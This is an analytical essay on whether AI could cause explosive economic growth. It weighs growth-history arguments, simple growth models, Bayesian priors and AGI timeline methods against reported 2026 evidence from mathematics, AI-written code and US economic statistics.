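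Mind uploading, which Hanson calls whole brain emulation, is the strongest rival to AI because it would produce workers who could be running within minutes. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to record the type and position of every part of every neuron, model how each part responds to signals, and run the complete model on a computer. Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands, or less.

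The obstacle to uploading is neuroscience. The largest simulation Hanson could cite had 8 million neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. In Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky guesses that existing computers may be powerful enough to run "digital people", his term for uploads and similar beings, but says researchers are nowhere near understanding the brain in enough detail. He thinks digital people could arrive within decades mainly because AI could speed up the research, which would make uploading more a result of AI than an alternative to it.

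In 2008 Hanson ranked the two the other way round. He thought copying the brain was the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century, and that other approaches were unlikely to succeed soon. One of these was Cyc, a database of common sense that its builders had spent 23 years filling, mostly by hand. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so someone with Hanson's view of economic history would probably now name a different technology, even though the history up to 2008 is the same.

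The next acceleration in growth may come from economic conditions or institutions rather than an invention. Robert Allen's account of the industrial revolution starts with English wages and coal prices, and other scholars emphasise institutions. A forecaster in 1700 trying to predict which machine would speed up growth might have missed the conditions that made machines worth inventing.

### Transformation and growth can come apart

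Even a technology that reaches the whole economy may not change its growth rate. Electricity and computers transformed daily life while frontier growth stayed at about 2% a year. Hanson found that no single technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003, and he says that fire, writing and plastics, though great inventions, also did not change the growth rates of their eras.

Growth can also speed up without a transformative new technology. World output grew about twice as fast after 1950 as between 1913 and 1950, largely because of population growth and catch-up in poorer countries. A forecaster therefore has to show that AI will change the world and also explain why it would affect growth when electricity did not.

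Hanson's explanation compares tasks to a landscape. The tasks people do best are high ground, the tasks machines do best are under water, and the water rises as machines improve. So far it has covered a little land at a time, and people have moved to higher ground, where their work has usually become more valuable. If machines came close to human ability in general, the water would reach a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* had already modelled this sequence, with machines at first raising wages and later replacing workers. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise its results as a rise in growth from 4.3% a year to around 40%.

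If computers were about to have this effect, economic statistics might show early signs of it. Davidson reports that the economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for such signs in American data, using measures such as wages, productivity and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Five suggested that the economy was not heading for explosive growth, and the other two suggested that explosive growth would not arrive until around 2100. Davidson took these results as a reason to doubt an explosion before 2040, but as only weak evidence about the second half of the century. The data end around 2014, so they contain almost nothing about the AI systems people use today.

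### When ideas produced people

The best argument for AI as the cause comes from Kremer's theory of why growth sped up, in which more ideas support more people, who have more ideas. Davidson gives a simple example. Suppose every 100 new ideas, such as better ways to farm or avoid disease, allow the population to double, and a small early population takes 3,000 years to have the first 100. If everyone has ideas at the same rate, twice as many people will need 1,500 years for the next 100, and four times as many will need 750.

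Davidson also cites a test by Kremer that does not depend on estimates of ancient output. Ten thousand years ago, Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island were cut off from one another. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their original populations. The chance of five regions matching in this way by luck is one in 120. But the ranking could have other causes. Eurasia, for instance, seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

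The feedback loop between population and ideas ended around 1880, when families in richer countries became smaller, a change demographers call the demographic transition. After that, new ideas made people richer instead of more numerous, and frontier growth soon stopped speeding up.

The timing fits the richest countries better than the world as a whole, where population growth kept rising until the 1960s. Davidson can explain this by assuming that ideas were also getting harder to find, so that a growing population was only enough to keep growth steady. But then the growing difficulty of finding ideas, rather than smaller families, may have ended the acceleration. He checked this in several growth models, and in most of them growth would have kept speeding up if population had continued to rise with output, even with ideas as hard to find as they have been. He thinks the demographic transition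 was probably the main cause, but accepts that it is reasonable to be unsure.

### The Duplicator

In "The Duplicator", another essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes a very simple way to restore the loop. He imagines a machine, taken from the comic strip Calvin and Hobbes, that copies people. Anyone can use it, each copy costs something to make, and the copies keep the original's skills and memories. Copies of a chief executive could then work at every level of the company. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could take up physics and computer science as well as biology.

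Output could now support more people again, who would have more ideas. Karnofsky thinks the economy could double every year or even every month until it ran into physical limits.

Growth explodes in this story because people can turn money into skilled adults almost at once, even though nobody is cleverer than before and the machine has nothing to do with AI. AI would have the same effect if it could do what skilled adults do, and so would digital people, but free energy and genetically enhanced children would not.

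### Why replacing workers makes growth accelerate

Economists call an input *accumulable* if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, because businesses can spend part of their output on building them. Workers were accumulable when more food meant more surviving children, and they would be again if businesses could buy AI systems to do the same jobs. The effect on growth follows from a standard equation for output:

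*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

*Y* is output, *A* is knowledge, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. The exponents add up to 1 because a second set of identical factories and staff would double output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%.

Knowledge grows through research, with diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from American data that implies doubling research effort eventually multiplies *A* by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. This is close to Charles Jones's estimate that doubling knowledge takes eight times as many researchers.

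Now let *X* stand for the amount of everything that output can buy, and let *c* be the sum of the exponents on those things, including 0.32 if output can buy research effort. Output is then proportional to *X*^*c*. If people invest a fixed share *s* of output:

1. The yearly increase in *X* is *sY*.
2. The growth rate of *X* is *sY*/*X*, which is proportional to *X*^(*c* − 1).
3. If *c* is below 1, growth slows as the economy gets larger. If *c* is exactly 1, growth is steady. If *c* is above 1, growth speeds up.

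The table applies this to four situations. The first uses an illustrative exponent of 0.3 for land, which nobody can make more of.

| Situation | What output can buy | *c* | Effect on output of doubling *X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | People, machines and research | 0.7 + 0.32 = 1.02 | 2.03 times |
| Since then | Machines | 0.3 | 1.23 times |
| AI replaces researchers only | Machines and research | 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 | 1.54 times |
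| AI replaces all workers | Machines, AI workers and research | 1 + 0.32 = 1.32 | 2.5 times |

In the second situation, growth continues only if something else increases, such as the number of human researchers. In the fourth, growth speeds up even if the population doesn't grow. AI doesn't have to do everything for this to happen, because *c* stays above 1 as long as the exponents on inputs that nobody can increase add up to less than 0.32.

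Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that labour is probably the only important input that people cannot now expand along with the economy. It estimates that energy use could grow 1,000-fold and the area of cities about 100-fold. If the economy grew 30% a year with no gains in energy efficiency, it would need 1,000 times as much energy after 26 years. Energy limits might therefore end explosive growth without preventing it from starting.

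AI that only did science might not be enough, for the reason given in the third row. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. An AI scientist could still raise growth dramatically by designing robots that take over everyone else's work. Davidson expects something like this, since he thinks AI that could do any remote job would probably lead quickly to good enough robots.

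### Where the speed comes from

Increasing returns explain why growth would speed up, but not why it would reach 30% a year this century. With *c* at 1.32, the growth rate rises by about a quarter each time *X* doubles. An economy growing at 3% a year would take more than a century to reach 30%.

Most of the speed has to come from cheap AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a second model in which nobody has any new ideas, and people simply invest in more machines and more AI workers. Growth settles above 30% a year if

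cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is again the share of output that people invest. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, using the price of computer hardware at the time and a best guess of how much computation the human brain does. People would then have to invest 20% of output, which is normal for a Western country.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If each one cost $150,000, people would have to invest everything they produced. The estimated cost could easily be that far off, because the study that supplied the best guess for the brain's computation also has a high estimate ten million times larger, as Karnofsky notes. Hardware is getting cheaper, though, and AI may need less computation than a brain to do the same job. Both are questions about computers, and they can't be answered from economic history.

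### What the growth record still adds

Davidson says that in one sense he is claiming this time will be different, because research on AI would have to pay off far better than the average research of the past century. In another sense, he is predicting a return to the conditions before 1880, when more output led to more workers. This parallel is the best reason to connect the long growth record with AI, because without a shared cause it would be a coincidence if AI arrived just in time to continue a growth curve that began with the first farmers.

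However, a shared cause doesn't establish when explosive growth would happen. Roodman's model puts it around 2043 because it assumes that the loop has been running all along. If the loop broke 140 years ago, it will restart when someone builds AI that can replace workers, and estimates of ancient populations can't help predict when that will be.

The argument also depends less on history than it seems to. The exponents in the fourth row of the table come from modern economies, so someone who had never seen a growth figure from before 1900 could reach the same conclusion. The older record adds some support for the theory that more people produce faster growth, but less than the general pattern suggests. With *c* at 1.02, each doubling of the early economy would have raised its growth rate by a few percent at most, whereas in Roodman's model the rate rises by about 46% on average. Either ideas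 were much easier to find in the past, or something besides the loop was speeding up growth.

Davidson's estimate would fall only moderately if it lost much of this support. If ignoring everything before 1900 lowered his confidence from 80% to 60% that AI would tend to make growth explode, his estimate would fall from 27% to 20%. Halving the chance that AI arrives in time would instead lower it from 27% to about 14%.

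The record of past growth matters more to someone who rejects the models because growth of 30% a year seems impossible. Growth has risen far beyond its earlier range before, so predicting another such rise is not enough reason to reject a model. But this reasoning applies equally to a model in which the rise is caused by mind uploading, or by something nobody has thought of yet.

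## Whether history shifts the burden of proof or only widens uncertainty

Anyone who rejects a growth model because 30% a year seems impossible must be very sure that the present pattern of growth will last. The long record of growth is a reason to be less sure. A small calculation shows how much difference this doubt makes, and why Karnofsky can describe its effect as a lighter burden of proof while Roodman describes it as a wider range of futures.

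### A worked mixture

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there are only two views of growth. On the first, steady growth is a lasting feature of modern economies, and explosive growth by 2100 has a 0.1% chance. On the second, economies can still move from one pattern of growth to another, as they did around the industrial revolution, and the chance is 20%. A forecaster who leans towards the first view but gives the second a quarter of the weight gets:

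0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.1%

Raising a prior of 0.1% to even odds takes a Bayes factor of 999, while raising a prior of 5.1% to even odds takes about 19. Reaching 10% takes a factor of 111 from the lower prior and about 2 from the higher one.

The median forecast hardly changes. Suppose both views agree that if growth doesn't explode, its rate in 2100 will be around 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The median then moves from 2.00% to 2.07%, while the average rises to at least 3.4% because even a small chance of 30% growth pulls it up. If the second view also includes a 20% chance of permanent collapse, the median returns to 2%, and each extreme has about a 5% chance.

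People who have read the same history can choose very different weights.

| Weight on the view that growth patterns can change | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 | Bayes factor needed for even odds | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 999 | 111 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 333 | 37 |
| 5% | 1.1% | 90 | 10 |
| 25% | 5.1% | 19 | 2 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 | None |
| 100% | 20% | 4 | None |

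A sceptic who gives the second view even 5% of the weight reduces the burden of proof by a factor of eleven.

To stay near the top of the table, the sceptic needs a reason for near-certainty, and 150 years of steady growth don't provide one. If the second view implies a 40% chance that the pattern changes, in either direction, in any 74 years, it gives a 36% chance of no change for 150 years. The first view makes that outcome certain, so the steady record is about 2.8 times as likely under the first view as under the second. Someone who started with equal weights would now give the second view 26%. Someone who gives it 1% today must have started at about 3%, so most of their confidence came from something other than the growth record.

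Judging by the older record, growth has changed its pattern at least once, so a starting weight of 3% looks low. A sceptic can still defend that figure by arguing that modern economies differ in kind from earlier ones.

The 20% needs defending as much as the weight does. Counting one past jump in 70 centuries gives about a 3% chance of another in the next hundred years. Even if any such jump would be explosive, using 3% instead of 20% would reduce the mixture to 0.8% and raise the Bayes factor needed for even odds to 120. Counting in doublings of output instead gives a 30% chance, which raises the mixture to 7.6% and lowers the factor to 12. The burden of proof for a forecaster who accepts the quarter weight therefore still depends heavily on whether they measure history in centuries or in doublings of output.

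### Why a wider forecast lightens the burden

A wider forecast gives more probability to extreme outcomes such as explosive growth. A normal distribution for growth centred on 2%, with a standard deviation of one point, gives growth above 5% a 0.13% chance. Doubling the standard deviation raises that chance to 6.7%, about 50 times as high. The chance of growth above 2% stays at 50%, so the extra uncertainty doesn't make a prediction of merely above-average growth any more likely to be right.

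Wider uncertainty makes it less likely that growth will stay the same. The chance of growth between 1.5% and 2.5% falls from 38% to 20%.

For a claim about explosive growth, then, admitting more uncertainty already lowers the burden of proof. Christiano's "maybe, maybe not" and Karnofsky's reply to people who find his forecast too wild can describe the same change in a prior, but they add different things to it. Karnofsky forecasts a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, or odds of 2 to 1. If 5.1% were the right prior for that claim, reaching his figure would take a Bayes factor of 37, compared with about 2,000 from a prior of 0.1%. The growth record can't supply the factor of 37, because the forecaster has already used it to reach 5.1%.

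Nor does the calculation give any positive reason to expect AI, because the 5.1% covers explosive growth from every cause.

### Other wild forecasts

A sceptic may object that if doubt about steady growth makes explosive growth less far-fetched, it does the same for stagnation, collapse and anything else that a confident forecast of 2% growth rules out.

The complaint is correct about stagnation and collapse, and supporters of the growth-anomaly argument should accept it. Davidson already thinks slow growth is more likely than an explosion. Someone who allows for an explosion but not a collapse needs a separate reason for treating them differently.

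Most other wild forecasts gain very little. Mixing in a new view raises a claim's probability substantially only if the new view makes the claim much more likely than the old one did. If someone predicts that people will teleport to work by 2100, a sceptic might put the chance at one in 100,000 if growth patterns are fixed and, generously, at one in 10,000 if they can change. Giving the second view a weight of one quarter raises the overall probability to only about one in 31,000. People doubt teleportation because of physics, and learning that growth was slow in the Bronze Age gives them no reason to doubt it less.

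The 5.1% also has to cover every way growth could explode, so a person with a hundred rival theories of how it will happen can't give 5% to each.

The complaint does rule out special treatment for AI. If someone forecast a permanent collapse by 2060 with arguments as careful and as speculative as Karnofsky's, that forecast would deserve similar consideration. Karnofsky seems willing to accept this. He says people should be open to "very wacky, disruptive, even revolutionary changes" over several decades, and he doesn't limit this to changes involving AI.

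### Who has to argue, and who pays for mistakes

The phrase "burden of proof" also covers matters that a probability can't settle. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely than not, so the same evidence can be enough in a civil court and too little in a criminal one. The criminal standard is higher because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Courts also have rules about which side must produce evidence, and a prosecutor who produces none will lose even if the defendant is probably guilty.

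The growth record is evidence about how likely transformative AI is, but it can't determine who has the burden of proof. Sceptics follow a sensible rule of debate when they ask whoever predicts transformative AI to defend that claim. But the prediction that growth will stay near 2% until 2100 is also a claim, and a lack of argument from the other side isn't evidence for it.

The cost of mistakes can matter more than where the burden of proof lies or how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose preparing for explosive growth costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if growth exploded. Preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. A sceptic at 0.1% shouldn't pay, but a forecaster at 5.1% should, even though the forecaster still thinks an explosion is very unlikely. The forecaster needs no evidence beyond the mixture to make this decision.

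Karnofsky allows that some people will ignore any claim that lacks a robust expert consensus, but he thinks they shouldn't ignore this one, "given the stakes". High stakes are a good reason to investigate an unlikely claim, but they don't make it more likely.

Wrongly expecting an intelligence explosion can also harm people. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says that belief in an intelligence explosion contributed to a large shift of charitable giving away from causes such as global health and development. If the belief is false, this mistake has deprived people of aid they would have received.

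### Thorstad's demand for strong evidence

Thorstad, a philosopher who wrote the paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that strong claims about growth need correspondingly strong evidence. He criticises the claim that AI systems will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

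Thorstad says that anyone who believes something like this must give "many excellent reasons". It isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that the evidence fails to rule it out or that a few considerations suggest it. Until someone gives such reasons, he recommends "very low credence".

That is a good answer to the claim that a wider range of futures supports an intelligence explosion. It is a weaker answer to the growth-anomaly argument, because Thorstad sets aside economic versions of the claim in a footnote, calling them highly contentious but worth serious consideration. The economic versions are also far more modest. An economy growing at 30% a year takes 26 years to grow a thousandfold, while Bostrom's model takes a year and a half. Past growth has never come close to the speed in Bostrom's model, so history reduces the burden of proof much less for an intelligence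 explosion than for an economic one.

Thorstad then gives four more reasons for doubt. One is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Another reason is that bottlenecks limit progress. Even if nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time were eliminated, the algorithm would be only ten times faster. A third is physical limits, since the transistors in the best chips were already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

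His last reason is that computer hardware has improved much faster than what people can do with it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

Thorstad notes that Davidson and Roodman already include falling research productivity in their models. Growth can still explode in those models because the economy puts more and more into research. His point about computers is weaker now than in 2022, when he wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure on which performance rose exponentially. METR's time horizons are now a candidate. Thorstad could reply that spending on AI has also soared, and that the length of a task is an odd measure of intelligence.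 Both replies are fair, but the evidence now includes an exponential rise in what models can do.

It is also unclear how many separate reasons Thorstad has for his scepticism. If accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim because research gets harder and bottlenecks appear, then those facts already lower the prior, and counting them again as evidence would overstate the case against it. He gives neither a reference class nor a number for this prior, so readers can't tell how much his conclusion depends on it.

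### A prior built without growth data

One of the priors Karnofsky considered was based on the history of AI research rather than of growth. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at Dartmouth. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a human doing the same work.

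Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the basic model, in which each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 failures by the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their very first year. Davidson replaced it with a more general formula, of which this is his preferred version:

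chance of success in the next year = 1 / (*γ* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of failed years so far, and 1/*γ* is the chance of success in the first year. Laplace's rule sets *γ* at 2. Davidson prefers 300, which gives a 1 in 364 chance of success in 2021 and about a 4% chance by 2036.

He chose 300 by looking at other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and at inventions that transformed work and society. A value of 300 implies a 25% chance of success within the first century of trying. He considers anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, and this choice affects the result more than any other.

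Time may be the wrong measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also counted each fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems, as a trial. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 on each measure.

| What counts as a trial | Low chance of early success | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
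| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The figures in the lower rows are higher because Davidson expected research and computing power to grow quickly, so that many trials would take place within a few years. He gave each measure an initial weight of 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far. That produced his central estimates of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. His range for 2100 runs from 5% to 35%.

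This method uses no growth data, yet it gives AI a higher starting probability than the mixture does. If capable AI has a 60% chance of causing explosive growth, as Davidson's other estimates imply, then a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 means roughly a 12% chance of AI-driven explosive growth. Raising Davidson's 13% to Karnofsky's forecast of about 50% by 2060 requires a Bayes factor of 7, and raising 20% to two-thirds by 2100 requires 8. Karnofsky reasonably concludes that the remaining burden of proof isn't enormous.

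History still influences the prior through the choice of 300. Davidson lets his isolated observer know about the impressive record of science over the last few centuries. A scholar in the year 1000 would have known of far fewer inventions that transformed society, so would sensibly have picked a much smaller chance of success. The prior therefore reflects the strangeness of the modern era, even though it uses no figures for economic output.

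One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a version of Epoch AI's explainer posted on the forum LessWrong, rejected the whole method, arguing that it made no sense to speak of a first trial with a definite probability and that the resulting prior was "useless". Davidson had argued that the method doesn't require AI research to really be a series of trials. The formula is a way of spreading probability over the total effort that AGI might need, and he expects other reasonable ways of doing so to change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two. His argument supports the formula, but the choice of 300 is still a judgement call.

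The argument from reference classes may again prove too much. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* listed other technologies that seem to belong to the same classes, including mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, accurate forecasting more than ten years ahead and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson replied to a similar objection that the inputs change with the goal. For example, alchemists started trying to make gold centuries ago, and no serious field now mainly aims to find the philosopher's stone.

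Davidson's reply works less well for life extension, which serious researchers do study. But the implication isn't absurd, because if ten such technologies each had a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, we should expect about two to arrive. Davidson wanted to test the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he left this for future research.

His criticism of Laplace's rule also helps the sceptic about growth. The rule gives steady growth a 67% chance of lasting until 2100, but it starts by assuming a 50% chance that the pattern would end in its first year. If that starting chance is 1 in 300 instead, the same 150 years of steady growth raise the 67% to 86%, and the chance of any change, up or down, falls from 33% to 14%.

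### Five years of failed trials

Davidson also calculated that if nobody built AGI by 2025, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. In the version that counts calendar years, the drop is almost entirely because less time would remain, since the chance of AGI in the next year falls only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369.

The estimate for 2036 fell during the years when AI improved most, because the person in isolation learns that nobody has built AGI but not how close anyone has come. Davidson intended the result as a starting point and said people should rely on it less if they trust more direct evidence. In 2021, he thought such evidence should lower the probability for the next few years, partly because AI was nowhere near human level at scientific research.

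That reason no longer holds, at least in mathematics. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

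AI also writes most of the code at the companies that build it. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September, and 80–90% at Anthropic and OpenAI. But only 11.9% of DeepMind's merge requests (proposals to add finished changes to the shared code) went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people still set the direction, corrected mistakes or rewrote important parts.

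### AI research that speeds up, or doesn't

If AI were about to make growth explode, one would expect AI research to speed up first. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It found that some parts of the work were becoming automated but humans remained involved.

A few weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

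Both accounts could be true. If every improvement takes more research than the last, AI may be doing a lot of work just to keep progress steady. Something important may also have changed between October and late November. For now, the October finding deserves more weight, because it comes from a formal assessment of whether research had sped up, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining his company's success in an interview.

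The gains look smaller outside software and mathematics. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Benjamin Jones's argument about waiting for a particle collider predicts this pattern.

The economic statistics are still ordinary. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that spending on AI infrastructure had helped raise growth. Growth of 4.3% is good but far from 30%, and part of it came from building data centres rather than from anything the AI produced. Output per hour is a better test of whether AI is making workers more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it 2.1% above its level a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years.

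These figures are strong evidence against an explosion in the next few years and weak evidence about the rest of the century. Suppose the economy had a 10% chance of looking this ordinary in 2026 if it were due to explode in 2030, a 95% chance if it were due to explode in 2070, and a 100% chance if it were never going to explode. The figures would then lower the odds of a 2030 explosion, relative to no explosion, by a factor of 10, and those of a 2070 explosion by a factor of about 1.05.

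### Where the prior still matters

The more direct evidence there is, the less a forecaster's starting probability matters, unless they started out nearly certain. The table shows how evidence of different strengths changes three starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | After a Bayes factor of 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5.1% | 35% | 84% | 98% |
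| 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |

Nobody can say exactly how strongly the results of 2026 support the claim that AI able to do nearly all cognitive work will arrive this century, but they would be very surprising if such AI were still several centuries away. Proofs are easier to check than most work, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about tasks that require judgement. Even so, these results are far more informative about AI than a count of years without success or a chart of world output. They should now outweigh any moderate prior on whether such AI will arrive this century.

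The same evidence is much less informative about what capable AI would do to the economy. Suppose two people now agree there is a 90% chance that AI will be able to do any remote job by 2080. If one gives such AI a 60% chance of making growth explode and the other gives it 2%, their forecasts of AI-driven explosive growth are 54% and 1.8%. They already agree about AI's abilities, so another famous proof won't bring their forecasts closer together.

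Priors about growth still matter in that dispute. The long record is a reason to give less weight to the argument that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, but not to ignore bottlenecks. Priors also affect forecasts of timing, since someone who expects steady growth will tend to assume that businesses will take decades to adopt AI. If progress in AI stalled for twenty years, forecasters would again have to rely on priors even to predict the arrival of transformative AI.

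Several years of American growth above 5% would be much better evidence on the economic question than any achievement in a laboratory.
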